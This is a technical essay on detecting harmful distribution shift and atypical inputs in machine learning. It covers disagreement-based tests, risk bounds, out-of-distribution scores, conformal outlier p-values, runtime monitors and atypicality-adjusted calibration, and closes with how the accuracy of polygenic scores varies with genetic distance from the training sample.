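With enough data, any difference between two populations becomes statistically significant, however trivial. For example, an analyst with 100,000 records would almost certainly detect a shift from N(0, 1) to N(0.1, 1). The analyst could safely ignore it, because a straight line fitted to 100 source cases has an expected squared error of 1.0400 in the source and 1.0405 in the target.

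Suppose instead that 99% of the target follows the source distribution and 1% sits at x = 4. The average error rises to about 1.064, an increase nearly fifty times the previous one, and the error for people at x = 4 is 3.42. Yet the best classifier for telling target from source is right only 50.5% of the time, so a test would need about 62,000 held-out cases to reach 80% power. This shift is more harmful than the previous one, but it is much harder to detect because it affects few people.

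Harmless shifts also occur in real data. Rabanser and colleagues found one in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits whose training and test images supposedly come from the same distribution. The sixes lean slightly further to the right in the training set than in the test set. The difference had a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ but did not harm the digit classifier. In another experiment, the source photographs showed 100 objects from one range of angles and the target photographs showed them from the opposite range. The tests detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

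Even a large shift can do little harm to a predictor's performance. In *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift*, Bayram and Ahmed (2023) trained classifiers on 20,000 simulated cases with two inputs. In one experiment they moved the mean of one input by three standard deviations, enough that an ideal classifier could distinguish shifted cases from the originals with 93% accuracy. Across this and their other two-input shifts, random forests, which combine many decision trees, lost only 0.1% to 2.08% of their performance. In the three-standard-deviation experiment, the shifted input affects the outcome only when it is negative, and the shift moved most cases out of that range. In simulations with four inputs, performance usually fell by more than 25%, which Bayram and Ahmed attribute mainly to the complexity of the relation the models had to learn.

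### Testing for harm

A shift is harmful if R_target(f) exceeds R_source(f) by more than some tolerance. When true outcomes arrive reasonably soon, an analyst can test this directly, but repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. A hospital that ran an ordinary 5% test on new patients every week would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) avoids this with confidence sequences, intervals that remain valid however often the analyst checks them. The hospital can then test after every patient without raising the overall false alarm rate. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) addresses the same problem. Prediction-powered methods in general combine a few true outcomes with many model predictions, which reduces the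 need for labels.

To reduce labeling, Rabanser and colleagues propose that an expert label only the cases that the classifier test most confidently assigns to the target. The analyst then measures the predictor's accuracy on those cases. This correctly separated harmful from harmless shifts in their experiments, but it still requires someone who can label the cases correctly.

Without outcomes for the target population, the analyst needs an indirect sign of error. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) introduced Detectron, which trains a second model, the critic, to agree with the deployed predictor on source data while contradicting it on as many target cases as possible. If the critic can contradict the predictor far more often on the target than on fresh source data, Detectron flags the shift as harmful. The reasoning is that a critic can contradict the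 predictor more easily where the source data don't determine the answer.

The disagreement test works only if some critic can represent the true relationship between inputs and outcomes. In the running example, suppose the critics are all straight lines and there are 10,000 source cases. Any line that fits the source well will have nearly the same bias at x = 4, about 1.5, so the critics' predictions would nearly match the predictor's and be about as wrong. Disagreement reveals variance, but not a bias that the models share. It also can't reveal conditional shift when the input distribution stays the same, and neither can any other method that uses only inputs and predictions.

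A computer can't train the critic by maximising the number of contradictions directly, so it has to maximise a smooth substitute. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) proposes a corrected substitute, which is equivalent to Detectron's for two classes but not for more than two.

Detectron needs access to the source data during deployment, which privacy rules may forbid. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, developed D3M to avoid this requirement. The last layer of their network has a probability distribution over its outputs instead of fixed values, so a monitor can draw many alternative sets of predictions without training a new model. Before deployment, the monitor repeatedly samples held-out source cases and, for each sample, records the highest rate at which any alternative set disagrees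 with the main predictions. After deployment, it calculates the same rate for a batch of target cases and raises an alarm if that rate is unusually large compared with the source rates.

Nguyen and colleagues tested both methods on three shifts known to reduce accuracy: heart patients at different hospitals, a newly collected version of a photograph benchmark, and lymph-node slides from different hospitals. The table gives the share of trials in which each test raised an alarm, with the false alarm rate set at 10%.

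| Test | Heart, 10 cases | Heart, 50 cases | Photographs, 10 cases | Photographs, 50 cases | Slides, 10 cases | Slides, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron | 24% | 82% | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% |
| D3M | 38% | 69% | 40% | 74% | 89% | 99% |
| Classifier test | 15% | 98% | 3% | 4% | 11% | 59% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 9% | 27% | 24% | 5% | 42% | 69% |

The disagreement methods did much better on the images, but the classifier test was the best for 50 heart patients. D3M's detection rate for 50 heart patients also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs.

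Since all three shifts were harmful, this table can't show whether the methods ignore harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with hospital records. They trained a model on admissions before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, and its performance barely changed in later years. D3M raised few alarms, fewer than the comparison methods. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on mixtures of that group and other ages. Performance fell clearly, and all the methods detected the shift. Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M has a low false alarm rate for harmless shifts, but only under assumptions about the shift and the true labels that a hospital couldn't check without outcomes.

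*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) uses a classifier test to compare feature attributions in the source with those in the target. A feature attribution measures how much an input pushed a prediction up or down. If the predictor ignores an input, that input's attribution is always zero, so the test does not flag changes in it. This removes one kind of irrelevant shift, but the test can still flag a change in attributions that does not make the predictions worse.

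### Bounding the change in risk

Instead of testing for harm, an analyst can try to calculate the most harm that a shift could do. One standard bound under covariate shift is

|R_target(f) − R_source(f)| ≤ L · W₁

L is the largest change in the loss per unit of distance between inputs. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the source inputs would have to move to match the target inputs.

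Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use this bound for a related problem. Suppose a hospital retrains its model on images from new scanners. The new model might do worse on patients with the old scanners, so TRACE bounds the change in risk on the source population, |R_source(new) − R_source(old)|. The bound adds up four terms:

- the gap between the old model's error on its training sample and its error in the source population
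- the same gap for the new model in the target population
- the difference between the two models' training errors, which TRACE estimates from how far their outputs differ on the same target inputs and how far the two samples lie apart
- a penalty for the shift, L · W₁, using the new model's L

TRACE assumes covariate shift, a bounded loss and a finite L, which rules out ordinary squared error on unbounded inputs. The true L is impossible to compute for a large network, so Anjidani and colleagues replace it with the 99th percentile of the slopes they observe on held-out cases. This makes the final number an estimate rather than a guarantee. The observed slopes are also weak evidence of how the loss behaves far from any observed case.

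The bound is loose. When Anjidani and colleagues adapted a photograph classifier to paintings, the bound was about 6 to 30 times the actual change in error. TRACE is more useful for ranking candidate models. In a test with 20 candidates adapted to sketches, a simplified TRACE score had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the actual change in error on photographs. At one threshold it separated harmful from harmless updates perfectly (AUC 1.0), but a simple measure of the model's confidence scored 0.98, and at a stricter threshold the two methods tied. The distance term was nearly the same for all 20 candidates, so the score effectively measured only how much the models' outputs had changed. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that measuring the shift helps.

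Like the classifier test, the Wasserstein distance can rank shifts in the wrong order. Moving everyone in the running example by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.1. Moving one person in a hundred to x = 4 does far more harm but gives a distance of only about 0.04.

### Background differences and accuracy in brain imaging

In *Population heterogeneity in clinical cohorts affects the predictive accuracy of brain imaging*, Benkarim, Paquola and colleagues (2022) measured how accuracy changes as training and test participants become less alike. They trained models to distinguish people with autism from typically developing people, using the strength of 4,950 connections between brain regions. The participants came from two collections, the Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange (ABIDE) and the Healthy Brain Network (HBN).

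The researchers combined each participant's age, sex and scanning site into a **propensity score**, here the probability of an autism diagnosis given those three variables. They paired autistic and typically developing participants with similar scores, which left 290 people in ABIDE and 126 in HBN. They then sorted the pairs by score into ten equal groups. They trained a model on five groups and tested it on each of the other five, repeating this for all 252 possible choices of training groups. They measured the gap between training and test data as the average absolute difference in score between a training participant and a test participant.

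In ABIDE, AUC fell as the gap grew (correlation −0.67), and at the largest gaps the models classified most people as typically developing. In HBN, AUC rose with the gap (correlation +0.41). Benkarim and colleagues suspect that sex explains much of the difference, since only 5 of the 290 ABIDE participants were female, compared with 45 of the 126 in HBN. When they analysed males and females in HBN separately, accuracy fell with the gap in both groups.

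Both patterns also appeared in simulated data. Accuracy fell as the gap widened if autistic and typically developing people differed less at extreme propensity scores, and rose if they differed more. A distant group can thus be easier to classify than a nearby one. Statistical corrections for age, sex and site made little difference, weakening the ABIDE correlation only to −0.54 or −0.60 depending on the method.

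The correlations look more precise than they are. Each comes from 1,260 combinations of training and test data, but these reuse the same ten groups of people, so one unusual group can affect hundreds of the combinations.

The propensity score is also an imperfect measure of distance. It gives the probability of a diagnosis, not the probability that someone belongs to the test set. People with quite different combinations of age, sex and site can also have the same score, so a gap of zero in scores doesn't mean the training data contained anyone similar to the person being tested.

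## Scoring how unusual one individual is

A single patient's input, x*, may be rare under the source distribution, but one input isn't enough to show that the distribution has changed. An analyst can estimate p_source(x*) from source data, but calculating the probability that x* came from the target also requires p_target(x*) and the proportion of patients who come from the target, which source data don't provide.

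The analyst can still compute a deviation score, which measures how far x* lies from the source data, and compare it with the scores of source people. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the analyst treats the individual as atypical.

### Mahalanobis distance

With one input, the obvious score is the number of standard deviations from the source mean. The **Mahalanobis distance** D extends this to several inputs and takes account of how they vary together:

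D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the source mean and Σ is the source covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each input and the covariance of each pair of inputs.

In the example of drug doses and kidney function, measure both inputs in standard deviations from their source means, z₁ and z₂, and suppose their correlation in the source is 0.8. The formula becomes

D² = (z₁² − 1.6·z₁z₂ + z₂²) / 0.36

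A patient whose dose and kidney function are both 1.5 standard deviations above average has D² = 2.5. A patient with the same dose but kidney function 1.5 standard deviations below average has D² = 22.5. Neither measurement is unusual alone, since about 13% of source patients are at least that far from the mean on any one input. But if the two inputs jointly follow a bell curve, the share of source patients with a larger D² is exp(−D²/2), which is 29% for the first patient and about one in 77,000 for the second.

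The Mahalanobis distance works best when the source forms a single elliptical cloud. If half the source patients are newborns and half are 60, the mean age is 30, and a 30-year-old gets a score near zero although the source contains nobody of that age.

Distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to what an image contains, so researchers usually measure distances between learned features, the values in a neural network's last layer before its output. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common version, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018. The analyst calculates the mean features of each class in the training data, and an image's score is D² from its features to the nearest class mean.

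### Neighbours, density and confidence

| Score (higher is more unusual) | Formula | What the analyst needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | D² | Source mean and covariance | Misses gaps between clusters |
| Nearest neighbours | Average distance to the k closest source cases | All the source cases | Depends on the units of each input |
| Density | −log p̂_source(x) | A fitted model of the source inputs | Depends on the scale of measurement |
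| Confidence | 1 − the largest class probability | A classifier's probabilities | Confidence can be high far from the data |
| Energy | −log Σ exp(g_c), summed over classes c | A classifier's raw outputs g_c | Raw outputs can be large far from the data |

The nearest-neighbour score handles clusters well, but a single source case can distort it. In the running example, a person at x = 4 is typically about 1.5 from the nearest of 100 source cases. If the source included someone at 3.9, the distance would be only 0.1, although the region would still be almost empty. Averaging the distances to several neighbours reduces this problem.

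If the density model is a single bell curve, −log p̂_source(x) equals D²/2 plus a constant, so it ranks people exactly as the Mahalanobis distance D does. More flexible models can represent clusters and gaps, but every density depends on the scale of measurement, so changing the scale can change which patients look unusual. For example, if the logarithm of a blood measurement follows N(0,1), the density on the log scale is highest for a patient whose measurement is 1, while the density on the original scale is highest at 0.37.

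Confidence and energy scores are computed from the classifier's own outputs. Suppose its raw outputs for two classes are 12 and 10 for one person, and 2 and 0 for another. Its confidence is 88% for both people, because confidence depends only on the difference between the outputs. The energy is −12.1 for the first person and −2.1 for the second, so the second counts as more unusual because their energy is higher. Both scores can mislead far from the source data. A logistic model whose log-odds equal x has a confidence of 98% at x = 4 and 99.995% at x = 10, whether or not its training data included values that large.

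### From a score to a decision

The figure of one in 77,000 relied on the bell curve, which real data often fail to follow in the tails. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a method that needs no such assumption. The analyst sets aside n source cases, called calibration cases, that play no part in building the score s. The **conformal p-value** of a new person is then

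p = (1 + number of calibration cases with s(Xᵢ) ≥ s(x*)) / (n + 1)

Suppose a hospital has 99 calibration cases, and two of them score at least as high as a new patient. The p-value is 3/100 = 0.03, so the hospital would flag the patient at a 5% threshold but not at 1%. Probably no calibration case would score as high as the patient with D² = 22.5, so that patient's p-value would be 0.01, the smallest possible with 99 cases. Confirming a rarity of one in 77,000 would take about 77,000 calibration cases.

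If the new patient comes from the source, the probability of a p-value at or below 0.05 is at most 5%. This holds for any score and any distribution of inputs, but it limits only false alarms. Random scores would also meet this limit, but they would not help find atypical people.

The 5% false alarm rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 cases, nine out of ten calibration sets give a rate between about 2% and 9%. With 9,999 cases, the range narrows to between 4.6% and 5.4%. Bates and colleagues construct adjusted p-values that keep the rate below the threshold for a chosen share of calibration sets, which sometimes reduces the number of outliers detected.

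Most flags can be false alarms even when the threshold flags source patients at the intended rate. If 10 of every 1,000 patients come from a different population and the score catches them all, a 5% threshold also flags about 50 source patients. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit the expected proportion of false alarms among the flags, still works on average when all patients share one calibration set. Sharing one invalidates Fisher's method, which combines the p-values to test whether a group contains any outliers. With three times as many patients as calibration cases, its false alarm rate is 20.5% instead of 5%, because a calibration set that is unrepresentative by chance distorts every patient's p-value at once.

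*ConfHit* (2026) gives a more general formula in which the score can also depend on the outcome. An analyst who knows a person's outcome could look for conditional atypicality by using the size of the prediction error as the score. However, one outcome may not be enough to detect it. In the running example, the line's prediction is typically off by about 1.9 for a conditionally atypical person at x = 0 with an average outcome of 2, but about 6% of source people have errors at least that large.

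### Choosing the inputs

Adding inputs to a score can hide an extreme value on the one that matters. With d independent N(0,1) inputs, D² has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d) across the source. If a person is at 4 on one input, only about one source person in 16,000 is as far from the mean on that input. If the score also includes 99 inputs on which this person is typical of the source, their D² will be about 115, against a source average of 100, and about one source person in seven will score higher.

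When a predictor uses many inputs, almost everyone is outside its training data in some sense. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2021 result by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that in high-dimensional data such as images, new cases almost never lie between the training cases, even when they come from the same source. Lying outside the training cases is therefore not a useful warning by itself.

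A score can miss people who are unusual in an input it leaves out. For example, a score that ignores age can't flag a toddler whose other measurements would be ordinary in an adult, and a genetic distance doesn't measure differences in diet.

Learned features have blind spots that are harder to predict, because training selects features for telling the source classes apart. A network can separate cats from trucks without learning any feature that separates cats from dogs. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then used the Mahalanobis distance between its features to try to pick out photographs of dogs. The AUC, here the probability that a dog scores as more unusual than a familiar image, was 0.537, barely better than chance.

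Irrelevant features add noise even when a network has also learned the right ones. Li and colleagues tested four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When they used examples of the foreign images to choose the most useful combinations of features, the AUC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But in one network, the combinations that worked best for one set of foreign images made detection worse for others. An analyst who doesn't know how the next person will differ therefore can't choose the best combinations in advance.

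The network's training also affects how well these scores work. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) added a training term that pulls each class into a tighter cluster. Classification improved, but the average AUC of a detector based on Mahalanobis distance fell slightly, from 0.948 to 0.937.

### Density models that rate foreign data as likely

Generative models can also fail to identify unusual inputs, even though they learn the distribution of the inputs rather than features chosen for classification. Li and colleagues recount that several research groups have found that such models can assign a higher density to foreign images than to familiar ones.

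One reason is that there may be almost nobody near the point of highest density. With 100 independent N(0,1) inputs, the density peaks where every input is average, at D² = 0. But D² is close to 100 for most source people, and fewer than one in 100,000 has a D² below 50. A person who was average on every input would be quite unlike the source population but would still get the lowest possible deviation score.

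A more accurate density model can be a worse detector. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a source distribution of N(0,1) and foreign inputs from N(2,1). The true source density gives someone at −2 the same score as someone at 2, although an input of −2 is about 400 times as likely under the source as under the foreign distribution. Ranking people by this density gives an AUC of 0.86. Ranking them by the input value itself gives 0.92, but the analyst must know in which direction the foreign inputs lie.

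The same conflict appeared in a test on ImageNet features. As Li and colleagues gradually replaced the estimated covariance matrix with a cruder one, the model fitted the source data less well but detected foreign images better.

### Unusual inputs and wrong predictions

Someone deciding whether to rely on a prediction mainly wants to know whether it is wrong. Guérin and colleagues argue that out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs from a distribution other than the training one, is a poor substitute for detecting errors. They simulated a perfect detector by using the known origin of every image, and tested it with two types of network on 27 combinations of in-distribution and out-of-distribution images.

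Some of the foreign images showed kinds of object that the network had no label for, so every prediction on them was wrong. The perfect detector still missed more than 7% of all errors in the median experiment with such images, because the networks also made mistakes on familiar images. When the foreign images were brightened, blurred or deliberately altered versions of familiar ones, the detector missed a larger share of errors and rejected many correct predictions. One network classified 93.7% of ordinary photographs correctly and 80.4% after moderate brightening, so rejecting all the brightened photographs would have discarded about four correct predictions for every error.

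Nor can a detector of unusual inputs catch errors caused by noise or conditional atypicality, since both can affect people with entirely typical inputs.

Li and colleagues raise a different objection, which is that classifier confidence often fails to identify foreign inputs. When they set thresholds on confidence-type scores to accept 95% of familiar images, the thresholds also accepted more than 60% of foreign ones, on average across 14 image classifiers. Familiar photographs containing several objects often got low confidence, since more than one label was correct. Li and colleagues count these as false alarms because they want detectors to recognise foreign inputs. But low confidence on an ambiguous photograph is a useful warning for someone who wants to know whether a label is reliable.

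The usual repairs have drawbacks. Training a classifier to be unsure about a sample of foreign images improved detection on most of the benchmarks that Li and colleagues tried, but it cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images. Another repair, which Detectron and D3M also use, is to measure how much plausible models disagree. That disagreement shrinks as the source data grow, even if the inputs are just as foreign.

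### The case for monitoring inputs

Engineers have a reason to flag unusual inputs even when the prediction might be right. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, point out that developers establish the safety of an autonomous system only for stated operating conditions. Operators need to know when the system has left those conditions, because the safety case no longer applies and a correct prediction may just be luck.

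In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) measured what input monitoring adds. They trained a network to locate runways in images taken during landing. An input monitor rejected any image whose brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges was extreme compared with the training images. An internal monitor rejected images whose features in the network fell outside the range seen in correct training predictions. The table gives percentages of all images.

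| Images | Network errors | Errors caught, input monitor | Correct results rejected, input monitor | Errors caught, internal monitor | Correct results rejected, internal monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.2% | 4.1% | 15.0% | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| Slight noise | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 3.9% | 11.4% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |

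Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because the input monitor caught many errors on corrupted images that the internal monitor missed. Guérin, Delmas and Guiochet co-wrote both this paper and the 2022 critique, so they evidently think input monitors can be useful alongside monitors that look for errors.

The results support the narrower conclusion that the input monitor is good at recognising some kinds of corruption but almost no help in finding errors among ordinary images. With slight noise, it caught every error by rejecting practically every image. On ordinary images, 21.5% of its rejections were errors, compared with 20.2% expected from random rejection and 38% for the internal monitor. Dario and colleagues accept high rejection rates for corrupted images, which they consider rare, but say that the monitors still reject too many correct results for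 use in safety-critical systems.

### Atypicality and overconfidence

A deviation score can also be used to adjust a prediction's stated confidence instead of rejecting the prediction. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, defined the atypicality of an input as

a(x) = −max over y of log p(x | y)

An input x is atypical if its likelihood p(x | y) is low for every class y. This likelihood was estimated by fitting a Gaussian to each class in the network's learned features, which ranks inputs in the same order as their Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. Using the average distance to the five nearest neighbours instead gave broadly similar results.

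In one study that sorted test cases into five equal groups by atypicality, accuracy fell as atypicality rose. Among predictions with similar confidence, those for atypical cases were more overconfident. The study also includes a proof that, for logistic regression with normally distributed inputs and a correctly specified model, overconfidence grows with distance from the mean, and that this effect is stronger when the training sample is smaller.

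The standard remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all log-probabilities by one number fitted on held-out data. Yuksekgonul and colleagues let the adjustment vary with atypicality:

log p_new(y | x) = φ(a(x)) · log p(y | x) + S_y + constant

Here φ is a quadratic function and S_y is a correction for each class, both fitted on held-out data. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, for the least and most atypical fifths of the test cases.

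| Test data | Group | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Adjusted for atypicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ResNet-50) | Least atypical | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| | Most atypical | 7.8 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | Least atypical | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| | Most atypical | 14.2 | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | Least atypical | 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| | Most atypical | 37.1 | 10.5 | 10.9 |
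| Sentence pairs | Least atypical | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| | Most atypical | 6.5 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

Adjusting for atypicality clearly helped the most atypical groups in ImageNet and the 10-class photographs. It made little difference for the sentence pairs and no useful difference for the 100-class photographs, where scaling with a single temperature had already removed most of the error.

The method can also change which class gets the highest probability. In one experiment, some classes were much rarer than others in the training data, but all classes were equally common in the held-out and test data. Accuracy was 71.6% for the most common fifth of classes and 11.3% for the rarest fifth. The adjustment lowered the first figure to 62.7%, raised the second to 31.8%, and raised average accuracy from 44% to 50%. But this is mostly a correction for label shift, because fitting S_y to balanced held-out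 data can raise the probabilities of rare classes without any information about how unusual an input is.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested Alpaca 7B, a small language model from 2023, measuring each prompt's atypicality by its negative log-probability. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 88.7% for the most typical quarter of prompts to 75.6% for the least typical. After adjustment, accuracy was 92.7% and 88.3%, respectively. Every additional word lowers a prompt's probability, so long reviews probably counted as atypical, and length may explain part of the difference in accuracy.

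In these experiments, the held-out and test cases came from the same distribution, and the most atypical fifth must include many cases that are only mildly unusual. For a person far more unusual than any held-out case, the correction would itself be an extrapolation, because the quadratic φ was not fitted to any data that extreme.

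## Polygenic scores: what distance does and does not predict for a person

A polygenic score predicts a trait, such as height, from the genetic variants a person carries. It multiplies each variant by an effect that researchers estimated in a large sample of other people, then adds up the results.

Polygenic scores are the best-measured case of accuracy changing with distance from the training data. Biobanks hold DNA and measured traits for hundreds of thousands of people. Most of the training samples are European, and ancestry varies continuously, so accuracy can be tested at almost every distance. The loss of accuracy between populations can be large. Mostafavi, Harpak and colleagues (2020), in *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group*, cite scores for height that explained about 11% of the variation in the UK and 3% in Japan.

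### Accuracy computed from DNA

Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, estimated genetic effects on 84 traits in 371,018 UK Biobank participants whom they classed as white British. They computed polygenic scores for 48,586 other UK Biobank participants and 36,778 people from ATLAS, a biobank in Los Angeles with more varied ancestry. They defined a person's genetic distance as the straight-line distance from the centre of the training data in the space of the first 20 principal components, the directions in which the training genomes vary most.

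Accuracy is normally a correlation across many people, so a single person needs a different definition. Ding and colleagues treated the true effects of the variants as random. They defined a person's accuracy as the squared correlation, over possible effects and training samples, between the person's score and their genetic value, which is the part of the trait that the variants determine. This works out as

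r² = 1 − (variance of the genetic value given the training data) / (variance of the genetic value beforehand)

If every variant's effect comes from the same bell curve and the training sample is large, the formula is approximately

r²(x) = 1 − (σₑ² / σ_β²) · [Σⱼ (xᵀvⱼ)² / λⱼ] / xᵀx

Here x is the person's standardised genotype, vⱼ is the j-th principal direction of the training genomes, and λⱼ measures how much those genomes vary along it. σ_β² is the variance of the effects, and σₑ² is the variance of the non-genetic part of the trait. The bracketed sum is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the training data. It is the leverage of x without the 1/n term, so the loss has the same cause as the variance of a fitted straight line.

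Dividing by λⱼ penalises combinations of variants that are rare in the source. Suppose two neighbouring variants almost always occur together in the source, and the pair adds 1 cm to height. We can estimate the total from the source data, but we can learn very little about how much each variant contributes. This doesn't matter for someone who carries both variants, but for someone who carries only one, the right addition could be 0 cm, 1 cm or anything in between.

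With the real data, the researchers drew at least 500 plausible sets of effects for each trait, computed each person's score under every set, and measured how much that person's scores varied. More variation means a lower computed accuracy. The calculation uses the training participants' traits, but not the trait of the person whose accuracy it estimates.

In ATLAS, the correlation between distance and computed accuracy averaged −0.95 across the 84 traits. It was weakest, at −0.71, for lipoprotein A, a blood particle. Its level depends on relatively few variants, and a distance based on the whole genome predicts accuracy less well for such traits.

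The decline also occurs within groups that researchers usually treat as uniform. Among ATLAS participants of European ancestries, average accuracy was 14% lower in the furthest tenth than in the nearest tenth. For height, the furthest tenth of this group had the same computed accuracy, 0.71, as the nearest tenth of Hispanic Latino participants. Distance also provides an accuracy estimate for the 6% of ATLAS participants whom the researchers could not assign to any ancestry group.

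A 14% drop in accuracy increases the typical error by much less than 14%. Suppose the variants account for half of a trait's variance, and r² is 0.80 in the nearest tenth of people. A 14% drop lowers r² to 0.69, so the score explains 34% of the trait's variance instead of 40%, and the typical error grows by about 5%.

These computed figures all assume that a variant has the same effect in people of every ancestry. That assumption excludes one kind of conditional shift, and Ding and colleagues describe their measure as an upper bound on the real accuracy. For example, a variant known as Duffy-null strongly affects counts of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, in people of African ancestry, but it is rare in the training data and the score leaves it out. The computed accuracy of the neutrophil score for African Americans is therefore too high.

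In ATLAS, the neutrophil scores also rose slightly with distance, while measured counts fell slightly. Scores for 82 of the 84 traits were correlated with distance, and for 30 traits the trait itself was correlated with distance in the opposite direction. *Tread lightly interpreting group differences in genetic risk* (2026) treats this mismatch as a separate problem from falling accuracy. The review warns that a difference in average scores between groups may not reflect a real difference in average genetic value. A correlation calculated within one group can't detect a shift in that group's average score, because adding the same amount to everyone's score leaves the correlation unchanged.

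Uncertainty estimates can fail at long distances even when the effects are the same for everyone. In simulations that made this assumption, the 90% intervals contained the true genetic value 89.7% of the time for the nearest tenth of people and 82.4% for the furthest, although the furthest people's intervals were 1.8 times as wide.

Ding and colleagues checked the height score against measured heights by dividing ATLAS into 20 bands of distance and correlating scores with heights inside each band. Accuracy again fell with distance, with a correlation of −0.92 between the two across the bands.

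### Errors measured in individuals

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Three open questions in polygenic score portability* that this earlier work mostly measured how uncertain a prediction should be. They instead measured how wrong each prediction turned out to be. They estimated effects for 15 traits in 336,923 white British participants of UK Biobank and tested the scores on 69,500 others. On their distance scale, the average training participant is at 1, Han Chinese people in Beijing average about 102 and Yoruba people in Ibadan about 193.

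The researchers first adjusted the traits for age, sex and distance, so that a real difference in average height between ancestries would not count as an error. Then, for each person, they squared the difference between the predicted and the measured trait.

The height score's average accuracy fell almost steadily with distance. Yet a flexible curve fitted to distance explained only 0.51% of the variation in squared error between individuals. The Townsend Deprivation Index, a measure of material deprivation, explained 0.02% to 0.53%, depending on the trait, and more than distance did for most traits. Errors were larger for more deprived people in 11 of the 15 traits. The researchers fitted distance and deprivation separately, so the two may partly account for the same errors if people of distant ancestry are also more deprived.

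Some traits did not follow the expected decline. Predictions of weight and body fat were most accurate at intermediate distances. For white blood cell count, the share of variation the score explained fell almost to zero a short distance from the training data, while prediction errors for individuals got smaller with distance.

A score's errors can shrink even as it becomes useless, if the trait varies less among people far from the source. Suppose white cell counts have a variance of 1 near the source and 0.6 far from it, and the predictions have a variance of 0.1 in both places. Near the source, a well-calibrated score has an average squared error of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Far away, if the predictions are unrelated to the counts, the error is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. Guessing the distant group's average for everyone would reduce it to 0.6.

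Wang, Lin and colleagues looked for the cause in lymphocytes, another type of white blood cell. They re-estimated the effect of each variant in the score using the 38,992 test participants nearest to the training data. The effect reversed direction for 31.7% of the variants for lymphocyte count, compared with 9.6% for triglycerides, a blood fat whose level is about as heritable. Some reversals must be due to chance in a sample of this size, but chance alone probably wouldn't produce such a gap between two similar traits. They hypothesize that natural selection on the immune system has varied between places and periods, so that the relevant variants change quickly.

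The lymphocyte score also varied more among distant people, because variants with large estimated effects were more common among them. When a score varies more but tracks the trait less, it will produce large differences between people that mean very little. Scores for 12 of the 15 traits instead varied less with distance.

Results for diseases depended on the measure of success. For type 2 diabetes, the researchers flagged everyone whose score was high enough to fall in the top quarter of the training sample. At medium and long distances, the share of flagged people who had diabetes stayed roughly constant, but the share of people with diabetes who were flagged went up. This second share can rise without any improvement in the score. If more of the distant people exceed the fixed cut-off, more of those with diabetes will be flagged, even if the score doesn't distinguish them from those without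 it.

### Expected accuracy and realised error

The correlation of −0.95 and the 0.51% are compatible because they describe different quantities. A person's expected squared error, R(x*) in the earlier notation, is an average over everything that the person's inputs leave undetermined. The realised squared error is a single draw, and such draws vary widely.

Suppose a trait has a variance of 1 and people are spread evenly over a range of distances. The variance of the prediction error rises linearly with distance, from 0.8 for the nearest people to 1.0 for the furthest. The score removes a fifth of the squared error for the nearest people and is no better than guessing the average for the furthest. If the errors are normally distributed around 0, distance explains the following share of the variation in squared error.

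1. The expected squared error v is spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.0, so its variance is 0.2²/12 = 0.0033.
2. An individual's squared error varies around v with a variance of 2v², which averages 1.63.
3. Distance therefore explains 0.0033 / (0.0033 + 1.63), or about 0.2%.

Averaging over people removes most of the noise in the second step. With 5,000 people in each bin, the noise variance is 1.63/5,000 = 0.0003, so the correlation between distance and average squared error is about √(0.0033 / 0.0036), or 0.95.

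| People in each average | Correlation between distance and squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 |
| 278 | 0.60 |
| 5,000 | 0.95 |

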